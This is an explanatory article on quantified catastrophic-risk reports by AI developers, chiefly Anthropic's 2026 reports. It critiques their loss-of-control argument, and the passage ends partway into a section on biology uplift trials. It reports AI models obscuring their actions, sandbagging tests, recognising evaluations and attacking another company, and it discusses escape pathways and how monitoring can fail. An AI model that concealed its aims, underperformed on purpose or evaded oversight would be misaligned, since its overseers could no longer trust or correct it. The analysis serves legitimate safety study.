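# Quantified risk reports for deployed AI models: measuring catastrophic risk and checking the estimates

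## Risk reports, and what makes a risk estimate measurable

A risk report is a public document in which an AI developer assesses how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, given the models' capabilities and safeguards. This use of the term comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, which published its first full risk report in February 2026 and its second in August. The catastrophes it considers include someone building a biological weapon with a model's help, and an AI system secretly tampering with the software or research of the organisation running it. There is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, as an insurer does for house fires, so the developer has to infer the risk from indirect evidence.

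On the web page for its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but their headline conclusions are verbal ratings such as "very low" or "low". In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concludes from low risk in every category that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". If the ratings are too vague to be proved wrong, nobody outside the company can check that conclusion either.

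A system card is the document that a developer publishes with the release of one model to report its tests and behaviour. According to Anthropic, a risk report differs in that it covers the safeguards as well as the model's abilities; covers the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use; and ends each category with an overall verdict on the risk. For example, a system card might show that a model answers hard questions in virology, while the risk report also has to cover who could get those answers past the filters and what they could then do.

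A risk report also differs from a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case starts from that conclusion, and the argument either supports it or fails. A risk report can conclude instead that a model poses significant risks. Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary policy that governs these reports, to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms and to explain whether the benefits justify them. In practice the two forms overlap. The loss-of-control part of the August report, for example, is a series of numbered claims leading to the conclusion that the risk is "low".

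### From a pilot to a periodic report

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, did not include risk reports. It rested on if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. In May 2025 the company published a Safeguards Report, which it later called a "proto-Risk Report". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first overall verdict on loss of control in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 28 October 2025. They assessed the models that Anthropic had deployed as of that summer and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that the policy might later impose, and released it with an internal review and an independent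 one by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evidence ran largely to 20 August (Anthropic, 2025), so the verdict was about ten weeks old when it was published.

A second sabotage report, for Claude Opus 4.6, followed on 10 February 2026. Anthropic's policy at the time called for an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it wrote the report anyway because ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It again judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

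Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy made risk reports a standing requirement. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that it had found its pre-set ability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic meant risk reports to handle this by weighing abilities, threats and safeguards together. The uncertainty remains, but it now lies in the judgement that a risk is "low" rather than in whether a model has crossed a line.

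Under version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months, with a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. Each report covers every model in public use on that date. It also covers internal models that could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those in earlier reports, always including any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each threat, the company must describe the evidence, the safeguards and the risk that remains after them, and must record where its practice departed from what the previous report described. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive it afterwards.

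A significantly more capable model triggers a separate analysis between reports. An early example is Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of 7 April 2026, which put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview at very low, but higher than for previous models.

Anthropic published its second full report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August with a coverage date of 15 July, the longest gap the policy permits. A third would be due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. No third report seems to have appeared by 20 October, when METR published its comments on the August edition in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

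### The ratings

Both reports cover four threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. Sabotage, which the August report renames "misalignment in high-stakes settings", concerns an AI model that misuses its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Automated research and development (R&D) concerns AI models that speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power, or that bring on the other dangers faster. The other two concern chemical and biological weapons. One covers known types, which are within reach of individuals or small groups, and the other covers novel types, which would take a better-resourced team.

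The February ratings below come from the report's summary table. The August misalignment rating comes from Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and the other three August ratings come from Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 | Account of the August rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage / misalignment in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | Axios |
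| Automated R&D in key domains | Very low | Low | Benzinga |
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | Benzinga |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Benzinga |

Secondary accounts disagree about the second row. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists automated R&D as staying at "low" and counts two ratings that rose, where the table has three. The February table rates it "Very low". METR (2026), in its review of that section, also describes it as an argument that the risk is very low, and finds the argument inadequately supported. The blogger's error may come from Anthropic's wording just below its table of ratings, where it writes that risks are "low for each of our priority threat models", although the table puts three of the four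 at some form of "very low". Anthropic was using "low" both as a specific rating and as a loose description of anything near the bottom of the scale.

The rows don't rate quite the same thing either. The February analysis centred on Claude Opus 4.6, while the August misalignment section centres on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The definition of the harm also changed. In February, sabotage could be inadvertent, and Anthropic listed "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" among its possible causes. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August edition, that the newer threat model explicitly leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. The rating therefore rose from "very low" to "low" while the definition of the harm narrowed, so the two ratings don't measure the same quantity.

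Readers also can't tell from the word "low" alone whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown or only trusts its own estimate less. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the passage that thezvi reproduces, the argument on its own terms supports "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Both accounts can be true, since the incidents may have caused the uncertainty.

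An ordered set of words, such as "very low" and "low", quantifies risk only in a weak sense. It ranks risks but doesn't show how far apart they are, and it can hide changes. The April update on Mythos Preview reported a higher risk than before but still called it "very low". The label would have been the same whether the risk had grown by a tenth or tenfold.

The policy doesn't require more. Its section on the contents of a risk report calls for an analysis of each threat, an overall assessment and a comparison of risks with benefits. It doesn't call for a probability or attach a numerical range to any rating, so the levels of risk are defined only in words. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic does set numerical thresholds for what its models can do. For example, it defines a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress as a doubling of the rate. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in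 effective scale (computing power times algorithmic efficiency), the doubled rate would bring about an 81-fold gain.

A reasonable argument for leaving it that way is that a figure such as 0.3% would suggest more precision than any current test of a language model can supply, and people would quote it without the caveats. After its first year under the policy, Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not confidently predict how far models were from a danger threshold, though it added that quantitative predictions may become necessary later. This argument applies to a single exact figure, but much less to a range or an upper bound such as "below 1%", which can be as wide as the evidence requires and still make a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

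### What other developers publish

The nearest equivalents at other companies are mostly standing policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled when Anthropic's own policy was at version 2.2, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework), Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework), Meta (the Frontier AI Framework) and xAI (the Risk Management Framework). These policies describe how a company intends to identify dangerous abilities and respond to them, but they don't report how much risk its current models pose. Findings appear in documents released with particular models, such as OpenAI's system cards. In September 2026, OpenAI also issued a statement on using safety cases, the arguments described above that an activity is safe enough, for training new frontier models.

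### What the word "risk" covers

In most technical fields, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills ten million people gives an expected 10,000 deaths, the same as a one-in-ten chance of an event that kills 100,000. The total for several possible harms is the sum of these products. A rating such as "very low" is ambiguous because it could describe either the probability alone or the product.

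Anthropic's treatment of sabotage shows how the factors can nest, because sabotage rarely kills anyone directly but makes a later disaster more likely. Anthropic therefore prioritizes sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and a footnote gives the figure as a proportional increase of 50% or more. Anthropic infers from this that the expected harm of sabotage could be about half that of the catastrophe itself. The footnote doesn't give the starting chance of the catastrophe, though, and the size of the added risk depends on it. A 50% increase would raise a 2% chance to 3%, but it would raise a 10% chance to 15%, which is five times as much added risk.

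The baseline is the frequency or success rate of a harm without the AI model. For weapons, it is how often people would attempt an attack and succeed with only textbooks and search engines. Uplift is the increase over the baseline that comes from the model's help.

Marginal and absolute risk also use different baselines. In the February report, marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the risks already posed by other developers' models. Absolute risk is the industry-wide level that would result if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. In an invented example, the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI and 3 in 1,000 once any capable model is available, and five companies sell equally capable models with equally weak filters. The industry has added 2 in 1,000, but if any one company withdrew its model, the attacker would use another, so each company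 can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero. To guard against this, the policy requires Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve the report if Anthropic finds the industry-wide level high and relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead.

The policy also uses "absolute risk" for the risk that remains after Anthropic's own safeguards, so the terms are not entirely consistent. The February summary table gives one rating for each threat, without a label showing which of the two it refers to.

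Risk also depends on exposure, which is the number of runs, users or attempts over which a failure could occur. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something disastrous on each run, independent of the other runs. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10% over 100,000 runs and above 99.99% over ten million. That difference comes entirely from the amount of use, and use of Claude inside and outside Anthropic changes from one report to the next.

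The severity that a risk estimate covers depends on how "catastrophic" is defined. Anthropic uses the word in its plain meaning, for the very worst that advanced AI might do, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems." California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. These include expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model's escape from its developer's control. A poison attack that killed 60 people with a model's expert help would meet California's threshold but, on most readings, fall far short of Anthropic's. The company acknowledges the difference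 and says that it deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents. "Very low" in its risk reports is therefore not an estimate for events of the size that the statute describes. Smaller disasters are generally more frequent than large ones, so the probability of crossing California's threshold could be many times higher.

### Six criteria for a measurable estimate

The following criteria are this reference's own working test. They come from no standard or statute. An estimate of catastrophic risk is measurable to the extent that it states:

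1. a defined harm, with a threshold of severity;
2. the models and uses that it covers;
3. a period over which the harm might occur;
4. a baseline for comparison;
5. a probability or a bound, with its uncertainty;
6. an observation that would count against it.

An estimate that meets all six can still be badly wrong. The point of them is that somebody could find out.

The February rating for sabotage, "very low but not negligible", is clearest about which models and uses it covers. Anthropic names the main model, Claude Opus 4.6, discusses other models more briefly, and describes how heavily its own staff use Opus 4.6 for coding and research. It acknowledges that it knows less about how outside organisations, including governments and other AI developers, use its models. Anthropic describes sabotage clearly but doesn't define the catastrophe it could lead to beyond the word's plain meaning.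 METR (2026), reviewing the separate sabotage report on the same model, takes "very low but not negligible" to refer to catastrophic outcomes that the model's misaligned actions "substantially enabled", which leaves open how much help is substantial.

The phrase doesn't specify a period or a baseline. The report is dated, but the rating could cover the months until the next report, the working life of Opus 4.6, or all later time, since the worry about sabotage is that a backdoor or a corrupted safety study could do its damage years afterwards. A probability that is tiny per month may be considerable per decade. The footnote on 50% shows that Anthropic thinks of sabotage as an increase on some existing likelihood, but it doesn't give a number for that likelihood.

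The trouble is most visible in the fifth criterion. One careful reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. For a catastrophe that kills ten million people, the first reading implies 100,000 expected deaths and the second implies 100. "Not negligible" implies a minimum probability but doesn't give a figure either, and what counts as negligible depends on the stakes, since a 1 in 100,000 chance is negligible for a broken window but not for a pandemic.

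The phrase "very low" specifies almost nothing that would count against the rating. A year without catastrophe is nearly as consistent with a risk of 1 in 20 as with a risk of 1 in 100,000. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against "very low", though not a refutation, and it would come too late to be useful. In practice, people do treat lesser events as evidence. METR agreed with the verdict on Opus 4.6 but would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without a major incident. Lesser events can also raise a rating, as happened with non-novel weapons. The February report cites classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous requests, among the protections for Anthropic's more capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts how these filters had failed to run on some traffic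 for eleven months, and the company responded with a higher rating in August. This would have been a stronger test if the February report had attached a number to the rating and listed in advance the findings that would raise it.

An estimate that met the criteria might read like this, with every figure invented: "Between 15 July 2026 and 15 January 2027, the probability that a Claude model working inside Anthropic deliberately plants a security flaw in production code, and that the flaw goes unnoticed for 30 days, is below 2%, with a plausible range from 0.01% to 2%. The comparable figure for human engineers over six months is 0.5%. One confirmed case in a later audit would count heavily against the bound." Outsiders with access to the code could check this estimate, but it covers only a step on the way to a catastrophe. The probability that a planted flaw leads to one would need a separate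 estimate.

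## The developer's written argument that loss-of-control risk is low

In the misalignment section of its August report, Anthropic tries to account for every step from a model's internal workings to a catastrophe. It defines the risk as a quantity, splits that quantity into parts and argues over more than fifty pages that each part is small, but it doesn't put a number on any of them. The argument is still easier to examine than a bare rating, because a reader can ask which part would have to be wrong for the risk to be much higher.

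### The quantity and its parts

Anthropic treats misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", so the same model can be misaligned in one situation and not in another. A computation counts as misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how its models should behave. The computation doesn't have to be observable, so scheming within a single pass through the network would count even if the model then wrote a harmless sentence.

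The commentator thezvi, who goes through the argument claim by claim, likes this definition apart from some details. But it makes misalignment harder to measure, because fully understanding a computation might require interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and Anthropic concedes that powerful enough tools may not exist yet. For now, the company has to infer misalignment mostly from behaviour.

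The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, after accounting for safeguards. Anthropic argues separately that two parts of this total are low: harm through pathways it hasn't listed, and harm from misalignment that a person or another AI engineered on purpose. The rest is "covered risk", which comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways.

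The pathways fall into four pairs. A model could weaken safety research by secretly working below its ability or by interfering with particular projects. It could help future misaligned models through flaws in code or the data that later models learn from. It could escape its developer's control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unsupervised on the developer's own. It could also cause harm inside another well-resourced AI developer or a major government.

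Anthropic then divides covered risk according to what it knows about the misalignment and how widely the misalignment shows itself:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is "known" when Anthropic has reason to think that it exists in a given form and degree. It is "severe" when it could contribute to one of the eight pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears in circumstances narrow enough for both to miss. Each term in the sum is a product, which can be written with *p*, *h* and *u* as shorthand:

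risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table gives Anthropic's rating for each factor and the numbered claim that supports it.

| Part of the risk | Factor | Rating | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Probability | High | Examples already observed |
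| Known misalignment | Expected harm | Low | Claim 2 |
| Known misalignment | Fraction unmitigated | Low | Claim 5 |
| Unknown severe pervasive | Probability | Very low | Claim 3 |
| Unknown severe pervasive | Expected harm | No rating | None |
| Unknown severe pervasive | Fraction unmitigated | Somewhat low | Claim 6 |
| Unknown severe context-dependent | Probability and expected harm together | Low | Claim 4 |
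| Unknown severe context-dependent | Fraction unmitigated | Low | Claim 5 |
| Natural misalignment, unlisted pathways | Whole term | Low | Claim 7 |
| Engineered misalignment | Whole term | Low | Claim 8 |

Claim 1 isn't in the table because it contains no factor rating. It concerns whether Anthropic could trust its own observations when it rated the factors.

Thezvi calls the sum and the products accounting identities. They are true by definition and useful only to somebody who can measure the pieces, so any doubt about the argument has to be about the ratings. For known misalignment, Anthropic accepts a high probability and relies on low harm and good safeguards. For pervasive misalignment, the argument depends almost entirely on the probability being very low. No claim limits the harm, which could be enormous if a model were badly misaligned in most of what it did, and Anthropic describes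 mitigation only as "somewhat likely". Anthropic accordingly spends about twelve pages on Claim 3 and less than one on Claim 6.

### The evidence behind the ratings

In Claim 2, Anthropic argues that when its models misbehaved, they were trying to do well at an assigned task and had no harmful aims of their own, and that none of the misbehavior it saw was catastrophic. It makes an exception for quiet underperformance, which is inherently hard to detect, and admits that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts from a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and the UK's AI Security Institute. Thezvi thinks the claim is reasonable for active catastrophic harm, but he worries that Anthropic takes too much comfort from the observation that misaligned actions served a task.

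Claim 3, on pervasive misalignment, brings together four kinds of evidence, and Anthropic grades each one:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, which makes it "unlikely" in the new ones.
- Researchers have deliberately trained misaligned models, and the resulting misbehaviour was not subtle. Anthropic infers that accidental misalignment on this scale is "somewhat unlikely".
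- The training of the covered models themselves is "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it, since Anthropic would expect to see signs during training of anything that later appeared in use.
- The alignment assessment, Anthropic's programme of tests and investigations before release, found none, which again makes it "unlikely".

From these items together, the developer concludes that the risk is "very unlikely". thezvi points out that outsiders can't easily check the two middle items, because they depend on the company's internal experiments and training details. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the section for METR, also worked from the report alone.

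Claim 4 applies the same reasoning to context-dependent misalignment, but with less confidence, because rarer behaviour leaves less evidence. Anthropic adds that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe through any of the pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough to do this. To thezvi, this is little more than an appeal to experience, though he thinks the conclusion is probably true.

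Claim 5 makes a similar argument from the defender's side. For reversible harm inside Anthropic, it argues that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts, that several would happen where the company monitors activity, that reviewers would notice at least one, and that the company could then repair the damage. Anthropic thinks irreversible harm would most likely involve a model escaping or running without supervision, and expects to stop either one before it caused a catastrophe. It considers harm through customers less likely because customers use the models less, and more conservatively, than Anthropic's own staff do.

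The third step is the weak one, according to thezvi, because reviewers already see and tolerate a good deal of minor misbehaviour, and dangerous misbehaviour might look the same. He also sees no reason to presume that an escape by Model 2 would be anything but quite bad.

### Why Claim 1 carries most of the others

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to assess and contain them without being noticed. In tests, the models are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving relevant thoughts out of what they write, at disguising their actions, and at choosing the right moment to misbehave.

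Most of the other claims rest on the inference that a problem Anthropic has not seen is probably absent. Claim 2 relies on the company having seen no sign of hidden aims behind the misbehaviour it knows about, Claim 3 on nothing severe having turned up in earlier models or the alignment assessment, and Claim 5 on the expectation that somebody would notice at least one attempt out of many. These inferences hold only if the models cannot hide their aims or behaviour. A model that could hide them would produce the same clean record, so Anthropic could learn very little from that record. Anthropic accepts this and acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

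The evidence for Claim 1 also comes largely from the kind of test whose reliability depends on Claim 1. A model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of those capabilities and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations and concedes that the models may be better at concealment than it believes. thezvi agrees that Claim 1 is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true over time.

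### What a shared assumption does to a small number

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on Claim 1. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.01% if Claim 1 holds and 2% if it fails, and that the chance of failure is 5%. The overall risk is then

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.1095%

or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the headline figure of 0.01%. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the case in which Claim 1 is false. Better safeguards that halved the risk when Claim 1 holds would reduce the total by only about 4%, whereas evidence that halved the chance of Claim 1 failing would reduce it by almost half.

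The overall risk stays within twice the headline figure only if the chance that Claim 1 fails is about 0.5% or less. A claim worded as "unlikely" expresses far less confidence than that.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the general point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper prompted by safety assessments of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Where an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely improbable, the chance that the argument itself contains a mistake is often far larger than the probability it arrives at. The full probability therefore has two parts:

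P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

An argument that is careful in every detail can make the first part arbitrarily small without changing the second. Mistakes can occur in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it or in the calculation. If Claim 1 were false, Anthropic's answer could be badly wrong even if its multiplication were correct.

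The formula doesn't show that the risk is high. If Claim 1 fails, Anthropic loses its reasons for thinking the models safe, but the models don't become dangerous as a result. A model that could deceive its overseers might not be inclined to. If the invented 2% were 0.05% instead, the total would be 0.012%, barely above the headline figure. The total therefore depends on how high the risk would be if Anthropic's evidence were worthless, which Anthropic doesn't estimate.

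### The February argument and its reliance on continuity

In February, Anthropic placed less weight on this one assumption. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and the full report that followed contained the same four claims. The first was that there was little prior reason to expect dangerous goals, because earlier models had not turned out to have them, training gave little incentive to develop them, and researchers found it hard to produce such models even when they tried. The second was that the alignment assessment had found no dangerous, coherent goals. The third was that Opus 4.6 couldn't have undermined that assessment, and the fourth was that it had limited ability to reason out of sight or to complete long software tasks.

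Opus 4.6's resemblance to earlier models supported much of this argument. In an appendix, Anthropic cited that resemblance as a reason to think that the model wasn't deceiving its evaluators, that it would behave in use much as it had in testing, and that the automated tools for evaluating and monitoring it could be trusted. This reasoning is sensible while each model is a small step beyond the last, because people have used the predecessor heavily for months and what they learned about it probably still applies.

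The argument also relied on the models' limits. Anthropic wrote in February that it would consider this kind of harm "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in checking their work. It would consider the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. Opus 4.6 fell between the two. This part of the argument weakens as models improve, because they move closer to the second case.

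Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview made the continuity argument harder to sustain, because its improvement over Opus 4.6 was, by thezvi's estimate, equivalent to several ordinary releases. In its April update on the model, Anthropic reported "a willingness to perform misaligned actions in service of completing difficult tasks", and said that earlier versions had, in rare cases, actively obscured what they were doing. It called this undesirable but didn't think it significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions. Anthropic was using the model heavily itself but had given access to only certain customers. It repeated, almost word for word, a sentence from February saying that it did not believe the model's "deception capabilities rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". By August, Anthropic had expanded this sentence into Claim 1 and moved it to the start of the argument.

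Anthropic still argues from continuity with earlier models. Their good record is the first support for Claim 3, and Model 2 is a smaller step beyond Mythos 5 than Mythos Preview was beyond Opus 4.6. The company also reviews new models before its staff start using them, and the evidence in those early reviews comes mostly or entirely from older versions of the model. In August, however, a reader can see how much support the earlier models' record provides if those models were able to hide something.

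### Why the rating rose when the argument did not change its answer

The executive summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 first described the alignment risk as "low". Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on 25 June 2026 to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, it raised its assessment to "low" out of caution, although it thought its claims probably still justified "very low". One of the incidents that prompted this caution was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI-hosting company Hugging Face, which had made Anthropic less sure that severe misalignment doesn't arise by accident.

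The two-part formula shows how this can be coherent. In the invented example, raising the chance that Claim 1 fails from 5% to 10% increases the overall risk from about 0.11% to 0.21%, although the argument's own figure stays at 0.01%. An incident at another company can cause such a change without affecting any single claim about Claude. Raising the rating for uncertainty therefore follows from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's reasoning. The rating would be more informative if Anthropic said how much it had added.

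It is harder to accept that the argument ever supported "very low" on its own terms. Total risk can't be smaller than its largest part. As thezvi points out, Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", so the total must be at least "low" even if covered risk is zero. Anthropic may have used "low" loosely in Claim 8, as it did in one sentence of the February report. In any case, thezvi would have rated the risk at least "low", and he leans towards "medium".

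### Is the list of pathways complete?

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic says in effect that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and arrived at the eight pathways, and that for each one it has a good case that the harm is unlikely or that Anthropic would catch or contain it. The same eight pathways appeared in February, followed by a short discussion of others. In August, the completeness of the list became a premise of the argument.

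thezvi disagrees with Claim 7. He finds the list useful but doesn't think that ruling out the eight pathways rules out everything else. Machine-learning researchers test a model on examples that they kept out of its training, since success on familiar examples proves little. By the same standard, eight dangers that Anthropic identified and then prepared for aren't a fair sample of the dangers it might face. He makes a related complaint about the style of argument, which often identifies the clearest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely and concludes that the danger as a whole is unlikely.

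His main example of an omission is incidental harm. The August threat model excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, yet most of what he saw in the events leading up to the Hugging Face attack was incidental damage, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. He also relays a case from Nate Soares, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which an AI that isn't misaligned itself could create a misaligned system by being careless about launching helper agents or training a successor. Under Anthropic's definition, that carelessness would be a failure of ability, and Anthropic's formula adds up only the harm from misaligned computations in the covered models.

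Anthropic's four stated limitations don't address the possibility that its list of eight pathways is incomplete. All four concern the models' abilities and inclinations, or how well the company can observe them. But the pathways are broad, and "undermining safety research" alone covers many specific acts. Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, and publishing it at least lets critics name what is missing. One partial test would be to count how many of the serious incidents since the list first appeared fit one of the eight descriptions. If a large share did not, a "low" rating for unlisted pathways would be hard to defend.

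### Does an absence of evidence count as evidence?

A clean result can count as evidence that a model is safe, and how much it counts depends on how likely tests and monitoring were to expose a misaligned model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model has a 10% chance of being misaligned before any testing, and that a safe model never triggers a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if tests and monitoring would expose a misaligned model 95% of the time, but only to about 8% if they would expose it 20% of the time. Claim 1 is Anthropic's reason for thinking its own situation is closer to the first case.

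The main threat to this argument is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and may understand its oversight better than the company thinks. A model might also underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, either because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or to improve its chances of release. Anthropic replies that it is working on more realistic tests, but concedes that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It also argues that it has stress-tested its alignment assessment and that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the results.

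thezvi thinks that awareness could undermine them quite a bit, and a lot more if the model is dangerously misaligned. The second half of his objection is the important one, since the 95% and 20% in the example are both probabilities for a misaligned model. How openly a well-behaved model acts when it recognises a test is no guide to either of them.

Training can also weaken the evidence, because developers who know what the assessment measures may train the model in ways that raise its scores without improving the behaviour the scores are meant to represent. Anthropic thinks it unlikely that this has distorted its results, but Claude raises the same concern in a review of the assessment included in Anthropic's report.

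Another stated limitation is that abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale. thezvi expects such tipping points. A capable model, like a cautious person, might avoid a risky action until it was confident of success, possibly long after it had become able to succeed. The clean record of weaker models would then be poor evidence about stronger ones, however good the monitoring.

Anthropic caught early versions of Mythos Preview obscuring their actions, which shows that such behaviour occurs and that the company can sometimes detect it, but not how many other cases it missed. Anthropic also didn't notice until a retrospective review that some of its evaluations gave models unintended internet access, which thezvi cites as a reason to doubt that it would notice misconduct.

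### Are the factors independent?

Multiplying *p*, *h* and *u* gives the right answer only if each factor is estimated in light of the others. Harm and mitigation are the clearest case, because the worst misalignment may also be the hardest to stop. Suppose there are ten equally likely kinds of misalignment. Nine cause 1 unit of harm each, which safeguards prevent entirely, and the tenth causes 1,000 units, which safeguards don't reduce at all. The average harm is about 101 units and the average fraction unmitigated is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives about 10 units, but the true average is 100. Rating the two factors separately would understate the risk tenfold, even if both ratings were correct.

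Anthropic partly allows for this by assessing irreversible harm separately from reversible harm, and by claiming less for its safeguards against pervasive misalignment than against the other kinds. thezvi doesn't think the second adjustment goes far enough. Severe pervasive misalignment that is still unknown has by definition already got past the training checks, the alignment assessment and the experience of internal use. Safeguards that rely on the same kind of observation would probably miss it too, so "somewhat likely to be mitigated" looks generous. Anthropic comes close to conceding the general point in another of its stated limitations, where it warns of context-dependent misalignment that is "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

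The four kinds of evidence for Claim 3 could all fail for the same reason. Combining several judgements of "unlikely" into "very unlikely" is justified when they could fail separately. In an invented example, the chance of misalignment again starts at 10%, and a misaligned model has a one-in-three chance of passing each of four independent checks, which a safe model always passes. Passing all four lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.14%. But if one misaligned model in five can conceal itself well enough to pass every check, and the rest face the same odds as before, passing all four leaves a chance of about 2.3%, roughly seventeen times higher. A fifth or sixth check of the same kind would barely lower it further, because it would not catch the models that can hide.

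Anthropic could avoid most of this by completing its table twice, once assuming Claim 1 holds and once assuming it fails, and then weighting the two results. It would need to give a probability for Claim 1 instead of the word "unlikely", and to add a rating for the expected harm from pervasive misalignment.

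## Experiments that measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker

In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference in success rates too large for chance to explain is probably due to the model. Researchers often report the result as the ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it.

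An estimate of misuse risk multiplies the baseline by the uplift ratio. In a hypothetical case where ten people a year attempt an attack, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success without AI, the baseline is 0.01 expected successes a year. An uplift of 1.5 raises this to 0.015, so the model adds 0.005, while an uplift of 3 adds 0.02. The ratio means little without the baseline, and it is undefined for people who would have no chance without AI, because their baseline is zero. The August report cites a 1.42-fold uplift from a study of 2025 models, which doesn't worry thezvi much. He would worry about something closer to tenfold, and most of all about people becoming able to do what they previously couldn't.

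### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It ran from June to August 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no instructions for the work itself.

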